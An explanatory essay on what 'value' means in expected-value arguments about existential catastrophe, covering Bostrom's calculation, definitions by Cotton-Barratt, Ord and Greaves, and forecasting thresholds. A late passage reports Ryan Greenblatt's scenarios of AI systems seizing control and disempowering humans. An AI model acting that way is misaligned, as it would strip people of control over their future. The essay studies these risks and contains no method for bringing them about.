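# How to specify the value that expected-value arguments about catastrophic risk maximise

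## What does an expected-value argument need from the word "value"?

Expected value is a standard way of comparing options whose outcomes are uncertain. One judges how good and how probable each possible outcome of an option is, then averages the values, weighted by probability. Insurers do this with money. Some philosophers apply the same method to the survival of humanity. Several of them conclude that reducing the risk of extinction (the end of humanity without a morally valuable successor), or of another existential catastrophe about as bad, does more expected good than almost anything else a person or a government could do.

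Unlike money, the goodness of a whole future doesn't come with a unit. So the conclusion of an expected-value argument depends on what "value" stands for and on whether anyone can assign meaningful numbers to it.

### Why a ranking is not enough

A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A value function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, so that better outcomes get higher numbers. If a prospect has outcomes $o_1, \dots, o_n$ with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and $v$ is the value function, the expected value of the prospect is

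$$EV = p_1 v(o_1) + p_2 v(o_2) + \dots + p_n v(o_n)$$

and the rule is to pick the option with the highest result.

Suppose a government is choosing between two policies. The first guarantees a modest future, in which humanity lasts a long time in reasonable comfort but never does anything remarkable. The second brings a 60% chance of a great future and a 40% chance of extinction. Everyone agrees that the great future is best, the modest one second and extinction worst. If extinction has a value of 0 and the great future a value of 1, the gamble has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The safe policy then has the higher expected value only if the modest future is worth more than 0.6.

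The ranking implies only that the modest future's value lies somewhere between 0 and 1. Someone who thinks a modest future contains most of what makes a great one good might put it at 0.9, and should play safe. Someone who puts it at 0.2 should gamble, even though the two agree about every probability and the order of every outcome.

Expected value can favour different policies even when the ranking of outcomes stays the same. If the modest future is worth 0.7, the safe policy beats the gamble by 0.7 to 0.6. Squaring all three values leaves extinction at 0 and the great future at 1 but lowers the modest future to 0.49, so the gamble wins although the ranking is unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives an everyday example, in which a walker faces a 60% chance of rain. She would most like to be dry without an umbrella, then dry with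 one, then wet. If those outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0, she should take the umbrella (5 against 4). If they are worth 8, 4 and 2, she should leave it at home (4 against 4.4).

The formula does not determine the missing number. The essay *On expected utility, part 2* illustrates this with a choice between going for a walk and staying in to guard a garden from deer. Anyone who accepts the rule and the probabilities, and then goes out, has implicitly judged how much the garden is worth compared with the walk. Likewise, a government that takes the gamble has implicitly rated the modest future at 0.6 or lower.

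The formula therefore needs a cardinal scale, on which the sizes of differences carry meaning as well as the order. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness gives only an order. Talc scores 1 and topaz 8, which means that topaz scratches talc, but the scores don't show how much harder it is. Celsius temperature is cardinal, since the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Comparing the two policies requires knowing whether the step from extinction to the modest future is more than one and a half times (0.6 divided by 0.4) as large as the step from the modest future to the great one.

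The zero and the unit of the scale are free choices, because that question does not involve the numbers 0 or 1. Multiplying every value by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each leaves the ratios between differences unchanged. Suppose extinction is worth −50 and the great future 50. The gamble is then worth 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × (−50) = 10. A modest future worth 0.6 on the old scale is also worth 10 on the new one, so the break-even point is the same. Neither the minus sign on extinction nor its earlier value of 0 means anything by itself. A phrase like "a thousand times as good" therefore has no meaning until the speaker specifies what counts as zero.

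### Three things that go by the name

Writers on these questions use "value" and "utility" almost interchangeably, but "utility" has a confusing history. In *Lessons from economics*, the philosopher John Broome thinks that moral philosophers should stop using "utility" to mean a person's good, because economists already use the word for something else.

In much of economic theory, utility represents one agent's preferences, so an outcome has more utility for her than another if and only if she prefers it. Expected utility theory also requires that she prefer one prospect to another if and only if it has higher expected utility. A theorem guarantees that such utilities exist if her preferences are consistent in certain ways. Neither requirement implies that she prefers what is good for her or for anyone else.

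The moral goodness of outcomes concerns which outcomes are better overall, regardless of who prefers them. Broome advises starting with the betterness ordering, which ranks outcomes or prospects by the relation "at least as good as", and treating any value function as a numerical representation of that ordering. The mathematics of expected value works equally well with this meaning of "value".

Economists who evaluate a policy often write a social welfare function, which takes every person's utility as its input and returns a score for society. If the function simply adds the utilities, they call it utilitarian. For the score to matter morally, "utility" must mean how well each person's life goes, and Broome thinks that economists moved to this meaning from the first meaning without an argument. If expected utility measures wellbeing, then one unit of wellbeing for certain is exactly as good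 for a person as a coin toss that gives her two units or none. Broome finds that hard to believe, since the risk may itself be bad for her, though he grants that the assumption has a more serious defence than economists first gave it.

Adding utilities across people is also difficult, because preferences alone give no common unit for the sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes two people who rank three holiday cities in the same order and would accept the same lotteries between them, so their utilities match perfectly. Yet one may love the top city, while the other merely finds it the least bad of the three.

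Arguments about catastrophic risk need the moral sense of "value". With the preference sense, they could serve only as advice to agents who already care about the long-term future in the right proportions. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) mentions the option of using a particular agent's utility function, but sets it aside and uses "an ethically warranted assignment of value" to outcomes.

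### From people's welfare to the value of an outcome

Choosing the moral sense of "value" doesn't settle how the welfare of individuals determines how good a whole outcome is. This question is unavoidable for catastrophic risk because any choice that affects the chance of extinction also affects who will ever be born. Four kinds of answer recur in the literature.

On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives. With $N$ people at an average welfare of $Q$, that is $N \times Q$. The article *Population Ethics* compares a world of 100 people at welfare 10 with a world of 200 people at welfare 5. The total view rates them as equally good because each has a total welfare of 1,000.

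The average view ranks worlds by $Q$ alone, so it ranks the smaller world higher. Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount $\alpha$ from each person's welfare before summing, which gives $N \times (Q - \alpha)$. An extra life then improves the world only if its welfare is above $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 4, the two worlds score 600 and 200.

All three views are impersonal, meaning that they count people whose existence depends on our choice. A person-affecting view considers only how well life goes for people who already exist or will exist whatever we choose. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for this idea is that we are in favour of "making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

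Greaves points out in *Population axiology* that the total view is well defined only relative to a zero on the scale of personal welfare, which most authors place where a life becomes worth living. The expected-value formula needs no such zero. If we lower the zero so that everybody's welfare in the two worlds above rises by 1, the tie at 1,000 becomes 1,100 against 1,200, and the larger world is now better. We can assign extinction any number, but where a life starts to be worth living is a moral question, and the ranking of populations depends on the answer.

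### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom's 2013 paper contains what is probably the best-known argument of this type. He supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain at least a billion people at a time. That makes $10^{18}$ years of human life, or $10^{16}$ lives of about a century each. He regards the figure as conservative, since it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Now take an action that lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, which is $10^{-8}$. Its expected value is

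$$10^{-8} \times 10^{16} = 10^{8}$$

lives, or, in Bostrom's wording, a hundred times the value of a million human lives.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts the multiplication but disputes the assumptions behind it. The product holds only if the $10^{-8}$ is an absolute reduction in cumulative risk over the whole billion years. To have even a $10^{-8}$ chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep the risk in each century to roughly two in a million, whereas many people who make these arguments put this century's risk at 15 to 20%. This objection is mostly about probabilities, but it also bears on value, because "no catastrophe this century" and "a billion more years of people" are different outcomes, and the $10^{16}$ applies only to the second.

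Bostrom explicitly assumes that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person already exists. He says that all these assumptions could be relaxed and that he is keeping to the simplest case. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, start from similar assumptions, with total welfare as the measure of value, and argue that their conclusion still holds under several changes to them. Still, the calculated expected value depends heavily on each assumption.

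The value of a cut in risk depends on who counts. Nearly all of the $10^{16}$ people will exist only if the catastrophe does not happen. Someone with a strict person-affecting view would count only the roughly 8 billion people alive now, and the same cut in risk would then be worth about 80 lives instead of a hundred million.

Multiplying by $10^{16}$ also presupposes that goods add up without limit, so that the last life contributes as much as the first. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, observe that additive views of this kind support "arguments from astronomical scale" and that non-additive ones need not. The average view is an easy case: if future people live exactly as well as people have lived on average so far, then adding $10^{16}$ of them changes nothing. (Tarsney and Thomas go on to show that many non-additive views behave like additive ones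 when there is a large enough population that our choices do not touch, so the gap may be narrower than it looks.)

The calculation allows for bad lives only through the word "usually". Greaves and MacAskill likewise assume that people's lives are, on average, clearly good. If one life in ten were so bad that it outweighed ten good ones, every group of ten would have a value of nine minus ten, and the same multiplication would count against survival. Most people will think that pessimistic, but whether it is true depends on what the future will be like and how suffering should be weighed against happiness, and we can't settle either question by arithmetic.

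Finally, an expected-value argument needs a scale. Bostrom's unit is one human life and his zero is extinction. He also gives a new life the same value as the life of a person we could save today, which lets him compare the future with saving a million people.

An expected-value argument doesn't need a precise value for the future, only a defensible reason to put that value above or below a threshold. Suppose the same money could either cut the risk by $10^{-8}$ or save a million lives for certain. Cutting the risk does more expected good if the future is worth more than $10^{14}$ lives. Bostrom's figure is a hundred times that threshold, while the most cautious of the three estimates that Greaves and MacAskill use is exactly $10^{14}$. Similarly, the government with its two policies needed to know only whether the modest future was worth more than 0.6.

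## Is "value" too vague to define an existential catastrophe?

An expected-value argument about extinction needs a value function only to compare a future that contains people with one that doesn't. An argument about existential catastrophe also needs one to decide which events count, because the category includes events that kill nobody, but only if they would be about as bad as extinction. So anyone estimating the probability of existential catastrophe must first judge how bad such events would be. If "value" is too vague for that judgement, both the probabilities and the stakes in the argument are vague.

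### Three definitions and two dictatorships

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a short report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) compared three definitions. The simplest equates existential catastrophe with extinction, defining it as an event that ends the existence of our descendants. This is easy to understand, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend using the term "extinction risk" whenever it will do.

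In their first test case, a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to rule out any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and the last humans die. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption, even though most of the harm came earlier, because once the regime was secure, something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually.

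Bostrom's definition handles this case well. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to end intelligent life from Earth too early or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The catastrophe happened when the regime took over, because the takeover destroyed that potential.

In the second test case, the regime leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. Cotton-Barratt and Ord find it unclear whether this is an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, and think either answer would be odd. If the takeover isn't an existential catastrophe, the category omits something we should avoid for the same reasons as the events it includes. If it is one and humanity later escapes, a "permanent" loss will have been temporary. They attribute the problem to treating potential as something a civilisation either has or lacks,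 since the regime greatly reduces potential without eliminating it.

They therefore define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction ...". Suppose a free future is worth 1 and a future under the regime is worth 0. If the takeover cuts the probability of a free future from 80% to 4%, expected value drops from 0.8 to 0.04, a loss of 95%. If the regime later closes the last way out, expected value drops from 0.04 to 0, and everything that remained is gone. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that this makes two existential catastrophes. (The first destroys nineteen times as much value as the second, so membership of the category doesn't settle how much effort an event deserves.)

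By "value" they mean "whatever it is we care about and want in the world". They add that "desirable" played the same part in Bostrom's definition, and he did need a value judgement too. But their definition needs a more demanding one. A rough comparison may be enough to call one future drastically worse than another, whereas a "large fraction" requires a cardinal scale and a zero. If we add 100 to every value in the example, the takeover lowers expected value from 100.8 to 100.04, or by less than one per cent, although nothing about the dictatorship has changed.

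### The objection on LessWrong

In the thread that announced the report *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* on LessWrong, an online forum, one commenter objected that the report's definition made everything depend on what "value" meant, and called the word "opaque, slippery, and subject to wildly different interpretation". For example, the commenter said, Christians would count an irrefutable discovery that the story of Jesus was a hoax as an existential catastrophe.

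Another reader replied that people can value different things and still discuss expected value without ambiguity, as long as everyone correctly communicates what they value. This reader accepted that, in the example, a non-Christian should try to keep Christians from making the discovery if it would destroy more value than the truth could bring to anyone. The critic then asked whether people were willing to define an existential catastrophe subjectively, arguing that a threat of extinction doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind, while expected value is "all in the eye of the beholder".

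The exchange conflates three complaints about the word "value": that it is ambiguous, that it is relative to the evaluator, and that what it names is hard to measure.

The reply answers the complaint about ambiguity. Two people who use "value" in different senses may talk past each other, and they can stop doing so by explaining themselves. Still, the explanation has to be fuller than the reply suggests. Announcing that one values freedom and happiness isn't enough, because the fraction of expected value that a dictatorship would destroy depends on how bad it is compared with both a free future and extinction. (Some philosophers doubt that "good outcome" has a clear enough meaning for such comparisons.)

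However carefully we explain "value", what counts as an existential catastrophe still depends on who is evaluating it. A Christian and an atheist could each describe their values perfectly and still disagree about whether the discovery would be a catastrophe. The report's side of the thread accepted this, calling value "deliberately subjective" and saying that what counts as an existential catastrophe should depend on one's moral framework. That seems harmless for one person deciding what to do, since she has to rely on her own best view of what matters anyway. It causes more trouble when people compare estimates. If one forecaster puts existential risk at 10% and another at 1%, they may agree about everything that will happen and disagree only about which of those things are terrible. *AGI catastrophe and takeover*, for example, combines the expected-value definition with an impartial concern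 for welfare, and on that combination human extinction need not be an existential catastrophe.

But the hoax is a weak example of relativity. One commenter doubted that Christians' real values are so different, since most avoid danger about as sensibly as anyone else. Another pointed out that the discovery would not destroy any value, because believers would only learn that the future had never been as good as they thought.

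The reply doesn't address the separate difficulty of measurement. Two people with identical, exactly stated values could still have no idea how much expected value an event would destroy, because the answer depends on the probabilities of events over an enormous stretch of time. Asked for a past existential catastrophe, one participant in the thread named the eruption of the Toba supervolcano, which they said about a thousand breeding pairs of humans survived. In hindsight, Toba seems not to have destroyed most expected value, since humanity recovered. But someone estimating humanity's prospects during the eruption might have put the chance of extinction at 90%, and on that estimate most of the expected value had been lost.

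In the other illustration, humanity has a 1% chance of settling the galaxy, which would be worth 1,000, and the future is otherwise worth 1. The expected value is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1 = 10.99. An event that rules out settlement reduces it to 1, a loss of 91%, even if no one alive would notice any difference. One commenter wasn't sure this should be called a catastrophe. The reply was that Bostrom had exactly such losses in mind. Either way, the verdict depends on a small probability that nobody can check, and on whether settling the galaxy really would make the future a thousand times as valuable.

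### Extinction as the measure

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, replaces the vague phrase "a large fraction of expected value" with a comparison between two losses. She first refines the definition of extinction. Humanity will die out eventually whatever we do, so only premature extinction matters. Being replaced by successors with our intelligence and capacity for wellbeing would not be a loss merely because they were a different species. She therefore counts only the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

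She then asks which other events would be similarly bad. Her examples include a nuclear war or pandemic after which a small population survives at subsistence level and never rebuilds an advanced civilisation, a permanent world dictatorship in which most people have bad lives, and climate change that permanently shrinks the number of people the Earth can support. On this approach, an existential catastrophe is any event at least nearly as bad as premature extinction.

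One of her candidate definitions puts this into an inequality. Leaving out the labels that she attaches to the probabilities, an event $C$ is an existential catastrophe if and only if

$$E[V, p] - E[V, p(\cdot \mid C)] > \alpha \left( E[V, p] - E[V, p(\cdot \mid X)] \right)$$

Here $V$ is the value function and $p$ is the set of probabilities that a particular evaluator's evidence supports at a particular time. $E[V, p]$ is the expected value of the future on those probabilities. $p(\cdot \mid C)$ is the same set of probabilities given that $C$ happens, so the left-hand side is the expected value lost through $C$. $X$ is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity, so the bracket on the right is the expected value lost through extinction, which Greaves treats as the expected value of humanity's future. The fraction $\alpha$, which is below 1, sets how close the loss from $C$ must come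 to the loss from extinction for $C$ to count as an existential catastrophe.

Suppose extinction is worth 0, the future has an expected value of 0.8, and some event would lower that to 0.2. The event would lose 0.6 of the 0.8 that extinction would lose, or 75%. It is therefore an existential catastrophe if $\alpha$ is 50%, but not if $\alpha$ is 90%. Greaves regards both settings as reasonable. She even thinks it desirable for $\alpha$ to be somewhat arbitrary, because the concept is arbitrary in the same way.

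The inequality avoids the problem of where to set zero on the value scale. Adding 100 to every value changes neither loss, since each is a difference, so the event still destroys 75% of the value that extinction would destroy. This improves on the 2015 wording and requires only a decision about what to compare the event with.

The vagueness of $\alpha$ also doesn't affect someone who maximises expected value, because she doesn't need the label "existential catastrophe". She can multiply the loss of 0.6 by the reduction in its probability and compare the result with other projects. The cut-off does matter to people who use the category itself, such as those who follow maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. If $\alpha$ is 90%, an event that destroys 89% of the future's expected value doesn't count under that rule, but one that destroys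 91% counts in full.

The benchmark is more fragile, because it works only if premature extinction is enormously bad, as Greaves acknowledges. She mentions people who doubt this because they hold person-affecting views, give much more weight to suffering than to happiness, or are concerned about what humans do to other animals. For someone who expects the future to be worth less than extinction, the inequality fails. If extinction has a value of 0, the expected value of the future is −0.2 and $\alpha$ is 50%, the right-hand side is −0.1. An event that makes no difference has a loss of 0, which is greater than −0.1, so it qualifies as an existential catastrophe. So does an event that makes the future slightly better. Greaves proposes that such people use another benchmark, but she doesn't specify one.

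Expected value also gives a precise meaning to "existential hope", the other half of the 2015 report's title. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly increases expected value an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden turn for the better. Existential hope is the chance of such an event. Escape from the dictatorship would be a eucatastrophe, and the origin of life was probably another.

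Greaves shows that preventing catastrophes and seeking eucatastrophes can be the same activity. Suppose the future is worth 1 if some condition holds, such as humanity settling space, and 0.2 if it does not. At even odds, expected value is 0.6. Meeting the condition would raise it by two-thirds, to 1, and missing it would lower it by two-thirds, to 0.2, so any effort that improves the odds both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. If the condition were already 95% likely, expected value would be 0.96. Meeting it would then raise expected value by only 0.04, while missing it would lower it by 0.76, so only the existential risk would remain.

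### Bringing about a loss and finding out about one

An event can lower our expectations by making the future worse or by revealing that it was already going to be worse than we thought. Early in the LessWrong thread, a commenter noted that if astronomers found a comet on course to destroy humanity, expected value would collapse on the day of the discovery. It would be absurd to call the discovery the catastrophe, and even more absurd to avoid looking for comets.

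One could try to avoid the problem by defining an existential catastrophe purely retrospectively, as an event that in fact causes the loss of most of the future's value. Greaves considers this a reasonable option, but it has a strange consequence. Suppose you help a stranger across the road. The delay changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later a descendant of one of those children founds a permanent world dictatorship. On the retrospective definition, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. This makes no practical difference, because refusing to help was just as likely to end in disaster, and Greaves thinks one could accept this result. To exclude such cases, the definition would have to require that the loss be predictable in some way, which leads back to expected value.

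Greaves examines the expected-value version with a case she calls Secret lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for most people. A resistance movement forms, and humanity reasonably hopes to overthrow the regime within a generation. But the dictators have AI technology that makes their rule permanent, and only an inner circle knows it. Greaves asks whether it would be an existential catastrophe if the public found out.

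Suppose recovery is worth 1, permanent dictatorship and extinction are both worth 0, and recovery is 90% likely on the public's evidence, so expected value is 0.9. The inequality above uses conditioning, which means calculating probabilities on the assumption that the event happens. If the public finds compelling evidence that the regime is permanent, then it almost certainly is. Expected value conditional on that discovery is therefore nearly 0, so the discovery itself counts as an existential catastrophe.

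To avoid this result, Greaves uses counterfactual imaging, which moves the probability of each possible world in which the event does not happen to the worlds that might have come about if it had happened, with the past unchanged. Finding evidence would not give the dictators any new technology. So the 10% probability of a permanent regime moves to worlds in which the regime is permanent and the public knows it, and the remaining 90% moves to worlds in which the regime is weak and the evidence is misleading. The discovery therefore leaves the probability of recovery at 90% and expected value at 0.9.

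Philosophers know the distinction between conditioning and imaging from Newcomb's problem, in which an agent's choice is evidence about whether a predictor has already put money in a box but cannot affect what is there. Evidence that the money is there counts in favour of a choice if we calculate expected value by conditioning, but not if we use imaging.

The result of imaging depends heavily on how one describes the event. Suppose a good future had a 95% probability before the takeover. Imaging on "a dictatorship takes over" might lower that only to 90%, since the public's evidence suggests that the regime will fall. Imaging on "a dictatorship takes over and can never be removed" lowers it to 0. The regime is the same in both cases, but it counts as an existential catastrophe only under the second description.

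Catastrophes that everyone already knows about raise a further puzzle. If a permanent dictatorship had begun in 2010, anyone evaluating it in 2023 would already have taken it into account in their probabilities. Neither conditioning nor imaging on it would then change those probabilities, so the dictatorship would seem not to be a catastrophe. Greaves suggests using the probabilities that people had before it began. She adds that theories of scientific evidence face the same difficulty with data that scientists already know, so whatever solves it there should also work here.

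Cotton-Barratt and Ord had instead defined expected value with objective probabilities. If the dictatorship is permanent, the objective chance of recovery is already close to zero before the public learns anything, so the discovery cannot lower it. When LessWrong readers asked where such probabilities come from, the report's defender suggested something like an average over the probabilities of many hypothetical observers. At least one reader could not see how averaging subjective opinions could produce an objective number.

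Greaves considers a more promising version of the idea. She rules out the probabilities of fundamental physics because, if physics is deterministic, whatever actually happens had a chance of 1 all along and no event could lower expected value. She looks instead to the chances that belong to large-scale descriptions of the world, such as the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would end in all-out nuclear war, which President Kennedy put at between one in three and even. But there are many levels of description, from chemistry to political science, and someone would have to decide which one counts. Mainly for that reason, she leans towards evidence-based probabilities and imaging, though she doesn't claim the matter is settled.

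None of these difficulties comes from the word "value". In Secret lock-in, the verdict changed with the choice of probabilities and the meaning of "brings about", even though the value function stayed the same. The critic on LessWrong was right that the expected-value definition relies heavily on its terms, but much of that reliance is on "expected" and "loss".

### Does "potential" avoid the problem?

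Most writers on existential risk appeal to loss of potential in their official definitions, rather than to extinction or expected value. Bostrom's definition, probably the most cited, is an example. *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes Toby Ord's later, shorter version: "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The phrase still appears in technical work on AI, such as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). One LessWrong commenter preferred Bostrom's definition to the expected-value one because it suits many systems of values and has more practical meaning.

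Greaves argues that "potential", once made precise, either gives the wrong answers or turns into expected value. She considers three ways of making it precise.

If potential means the value of the best future that is still possible, hardly anything could reduce it, because hardly any future ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle put every atom of humanity back in place. A dictatorship with roughly a 1% chance of being overthrown raises a more serious problem. If recovery is worth 1 and permanent dictatorship 0, the best possible future is still worth 1 after the takeover, so potential has not fallen, even though expected value has fallen to 0.01. One could reply that a 1% chance is not a "live" possibility, but that makes the size of the probability decisive, and expected value is the standard way of taking probabilities into account.

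So potential might simply be expected value, and then the two definitions coincide.

Humanity's potential might instead be the expected value of the future on the assumption that humanity acts as well as it can. This is closer to how people talk about the potential of a gifted but lazy student. Greaves rejects this definition because many existential catastrophes, such as permanent dictatorships, consist of people behaving very badly, which the assumption rules out. The dictators are part of humanity, and the best thing they could do is resign, so their seizure of power would leave humanity's potential almost intact. One could limit the assumption to the people the regime oppresses. Potential would then fall after the takeover, as it should, but someone would have to decide whose bad behaviour to take for granted. Greaves doesn't claim that her argument is conclusive, and limiting the assumption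 in this way is probably the best reply for a defender of "potential".

Defining existential catastrophe as a loss of "potential" still requires a value function. A civilisation has the potential to do many things, including torture itself for a billion years, and nobody would regret losing that potential. Bostrom's definition needs the word "desirable" to exclude such losses. *Are existential risks just about humanity?* considers "potential for value in the universe", which mentions value explicitly, as a possible improvement, but then raises doubts about that wording too.

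Potential probably does suit many moral outlooks in the obvious cases, where extinction or permanent tyranny would ruin nearly everyone's hopes. In harder cases it conceals a disagreement. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, points out that a civilisation which lives happily on Earth until the sun dies, but never spreads across the universe, would count as an existential catastrophe. Many people would call that a success. (Whether the definition thereby favours one moral outlook is a further question.)

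Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value, with extinction as the baseline. She adds "permanent" because of an invented case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all with lives of torture. They have no descendants, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. If there are enough victims, the expected value lost is as great as in extinction, but the case is nothing like the ones that worry people in practice. Arepo is sceptical of the permanence condition because, in any realistic case, "unrecoverable" means only that recovery is improbable, so one still has to estimate expected value.

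### Counting deaths instead

Forecasters need questions that someone can eventually settle, and nobody can settle whether the world has lost most of its expected value. So they replace the value judgement with a description, such as a head count. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential risk assessment*, worry that terms like "existential catastrophe" can be both normative and non-normative. A reader may mistakenly multiply a forecaster's probability for a head count by a loss of value that the head count was not meant to measure.

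The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, defined its outcomes descriptively. A catastrophe was the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction was a population below 5,000. People who disagreed about ethics could therefore forecast the same events. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median domain expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a person with a record of accurate short-range predictions, gave 9% and 1%.

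A drawback of defining a catastrophe by description is that its estimated probability depends on where one draws the line, as Baum (2020) emphasises in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed experts judged that 18 of 24 risks from AI had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, which could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms.

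Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) kept the threshold at a tenth of the world's population, which is over 800 million people. Its median expert gave a 0.08% chance of an AI-related catastrophe on that scale by 2030 if AI progress is slow, and 1% if it is rapid. The two surveys used different questions and respondents, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold. But anyone who quoted figures from both as "the risk of catastrophe from AI" would be comparing a million deaths with over 800 million.

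Fixed numbers also become outdated. Arepo considers a threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses for a global catastrophe. Covid probably passed both, yet Arepo isn't sure that people who study these risks treat it as a global catastrophe. The world economy also grew about two and a half times in twenty years, so a $10 trillion loss was a much smaller share of output at the end of that period than at the start.

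For expected value, it matters most that a threshold selects the right events. Death-toll thresholds include some wrong events and miss some right ones. The table applies three descriptive definitions and the expected-value definition to some invented cases. The collapse definition, from a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, requires either world output below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or a population below one million, lasting at least a million years and beginning before 2100.

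| Case | Over 10% die within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | Large loss of expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills 15% of humanity in two years, and society recovers fully | Yes | No | No | Probably not |
| Birth rates fall until 500,000 people remain, and numbers never recover | No, if the decline is slow | No | Yes | Yes, on the total view |
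| A permanent world dictatorship takes power without a war and keeps the economy running | No | No | No | Yes, if most lives under it are bad enough |

The dictatorship that led Cotton-Barratt and Ord to abandon the extinction definition would not meet any threshold in the table. Forecasters can add a question for it, and the 2026 survey included a separate question about authoritarianism, though it covered something far short of a single regime that nobody can ever remove. The median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that, with rapid AI progress, two more of the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

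Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which used the collapse definition, compared the forecasts of 11 people who were worried about AI with those of 11 sceptics. The worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. When the question covered the next thousand years and added large falls in population and very low wellbeing, the medians were 40% and 30%. The smaller gap doesn't show that the groups had mostly disagreed about a definition, because the second question changed the period as well as the list of outcomes. A third question kept the deadline of 2100 and asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the medians were still far apart, at 32% and 1%. Timing probably explains much of the difference, since the sceptics spread their probability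 over the whole millennium.

The researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that the collapse definition would capture only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expects from AI takeover. In one scenario, AI systems seize control and keep nearly all resources, but leave a tiny share to the surviving humans. The economy grows rapidly, and the population never falls below a million. In another, AI systems acquire legal rights and gradually outcompete everyone without killing anybody. Greenblatt conceded that people might disagree about how bad the second scenario would be, since everyone alive could live out a comfortable life.

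In the exchange, partly reproduced in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, Josh Rosenberg, one of the study's authors, said the team had wanted a definition closer to Ord's but, after interviews with experts, could not find satisfactory criteria for "unrecoverable dystopia" or for the destruction of humanity's potential. Greenblatt suggested asking whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. He also wanted to exclude successors that humans had deliberately chosen, unless the people who chose them would later think that better-aligned successors would have been much better. This extra condition makes the forecasting question depend on a value judgement again.

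Greaves explains that this keeps happening because a descriptive definition picks out the events its author believes are the important bad ones, so it depends on the author's values and on guesses about the future. The collapse definition works well if the terrible futures are poor or nearly empty, but Greenblatt expects terrible futures that are rich.

A more modest approach is to define several outcomes separately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as three endpoints, each with its own probability: biological extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment. Forecasters can then work on each endpoint without ranking them, but anyone deciding how to spend money on prevention also needs to know how bad each is relative to the others. If one policy cuts the probability of extinction by one percentage point and another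 cuts the probability of permanent disempowerment by two, the second does more good only if disempowerment is more than half as bad as extinction.

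## Can value be defined by choices between gambles?

Whether permanent disempowerment is more than half as bad as extinction is a question about how good whole futures are. Several philosophers have doubted that such questions make sense, because they think a phrase like "a good state of affairs" has no clear meaning by itself. This objection is more fundamental than the complaint on LessWrong that people mean different things by "value".

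### A good what?

In *Good and Evil* (1956), the philosopher Peter Geach argues that "good" always works like "big", not like "red". "This is a red book" splits into "this is a book" and "this is red". "This is a big flea" doesn't split into "this is a flea" and "this is big". If it did, we could infer that a big flea is a big animal. If I can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together we know that it is a red car. But nobody could discover that something is a good car by combining one report that it is good with another that it is a car.

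So "good" needs a noun that supplies a standard. "Car" does, but Geach thinks "event" is too empty a word to do so. His example is the murder of Caesar, which was a bad thing to happen to a living organism but a good fate for a man who wanted divine worship. He writes that to ask whether it was a good or bad event "would be senseless". Human extinction is also an event, so if Geach is right, we can ask how bad it would be for the people who died, but not how bad an event it would be.

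Philippa Foot turned this argument against utilitarianism in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) explains, she held that "state of affairs" is too thin a category to set a standard of goodness, and that when we seem to call a state of affairs simply good, we usually mean it is good for someone we haven't mentioned. In an interview with Alex Voorhoeve, published in *The Grammar of Goodness* (2009), she recalled that she "couldn't get my feet on the ground" with the idea of the best state of affairs.

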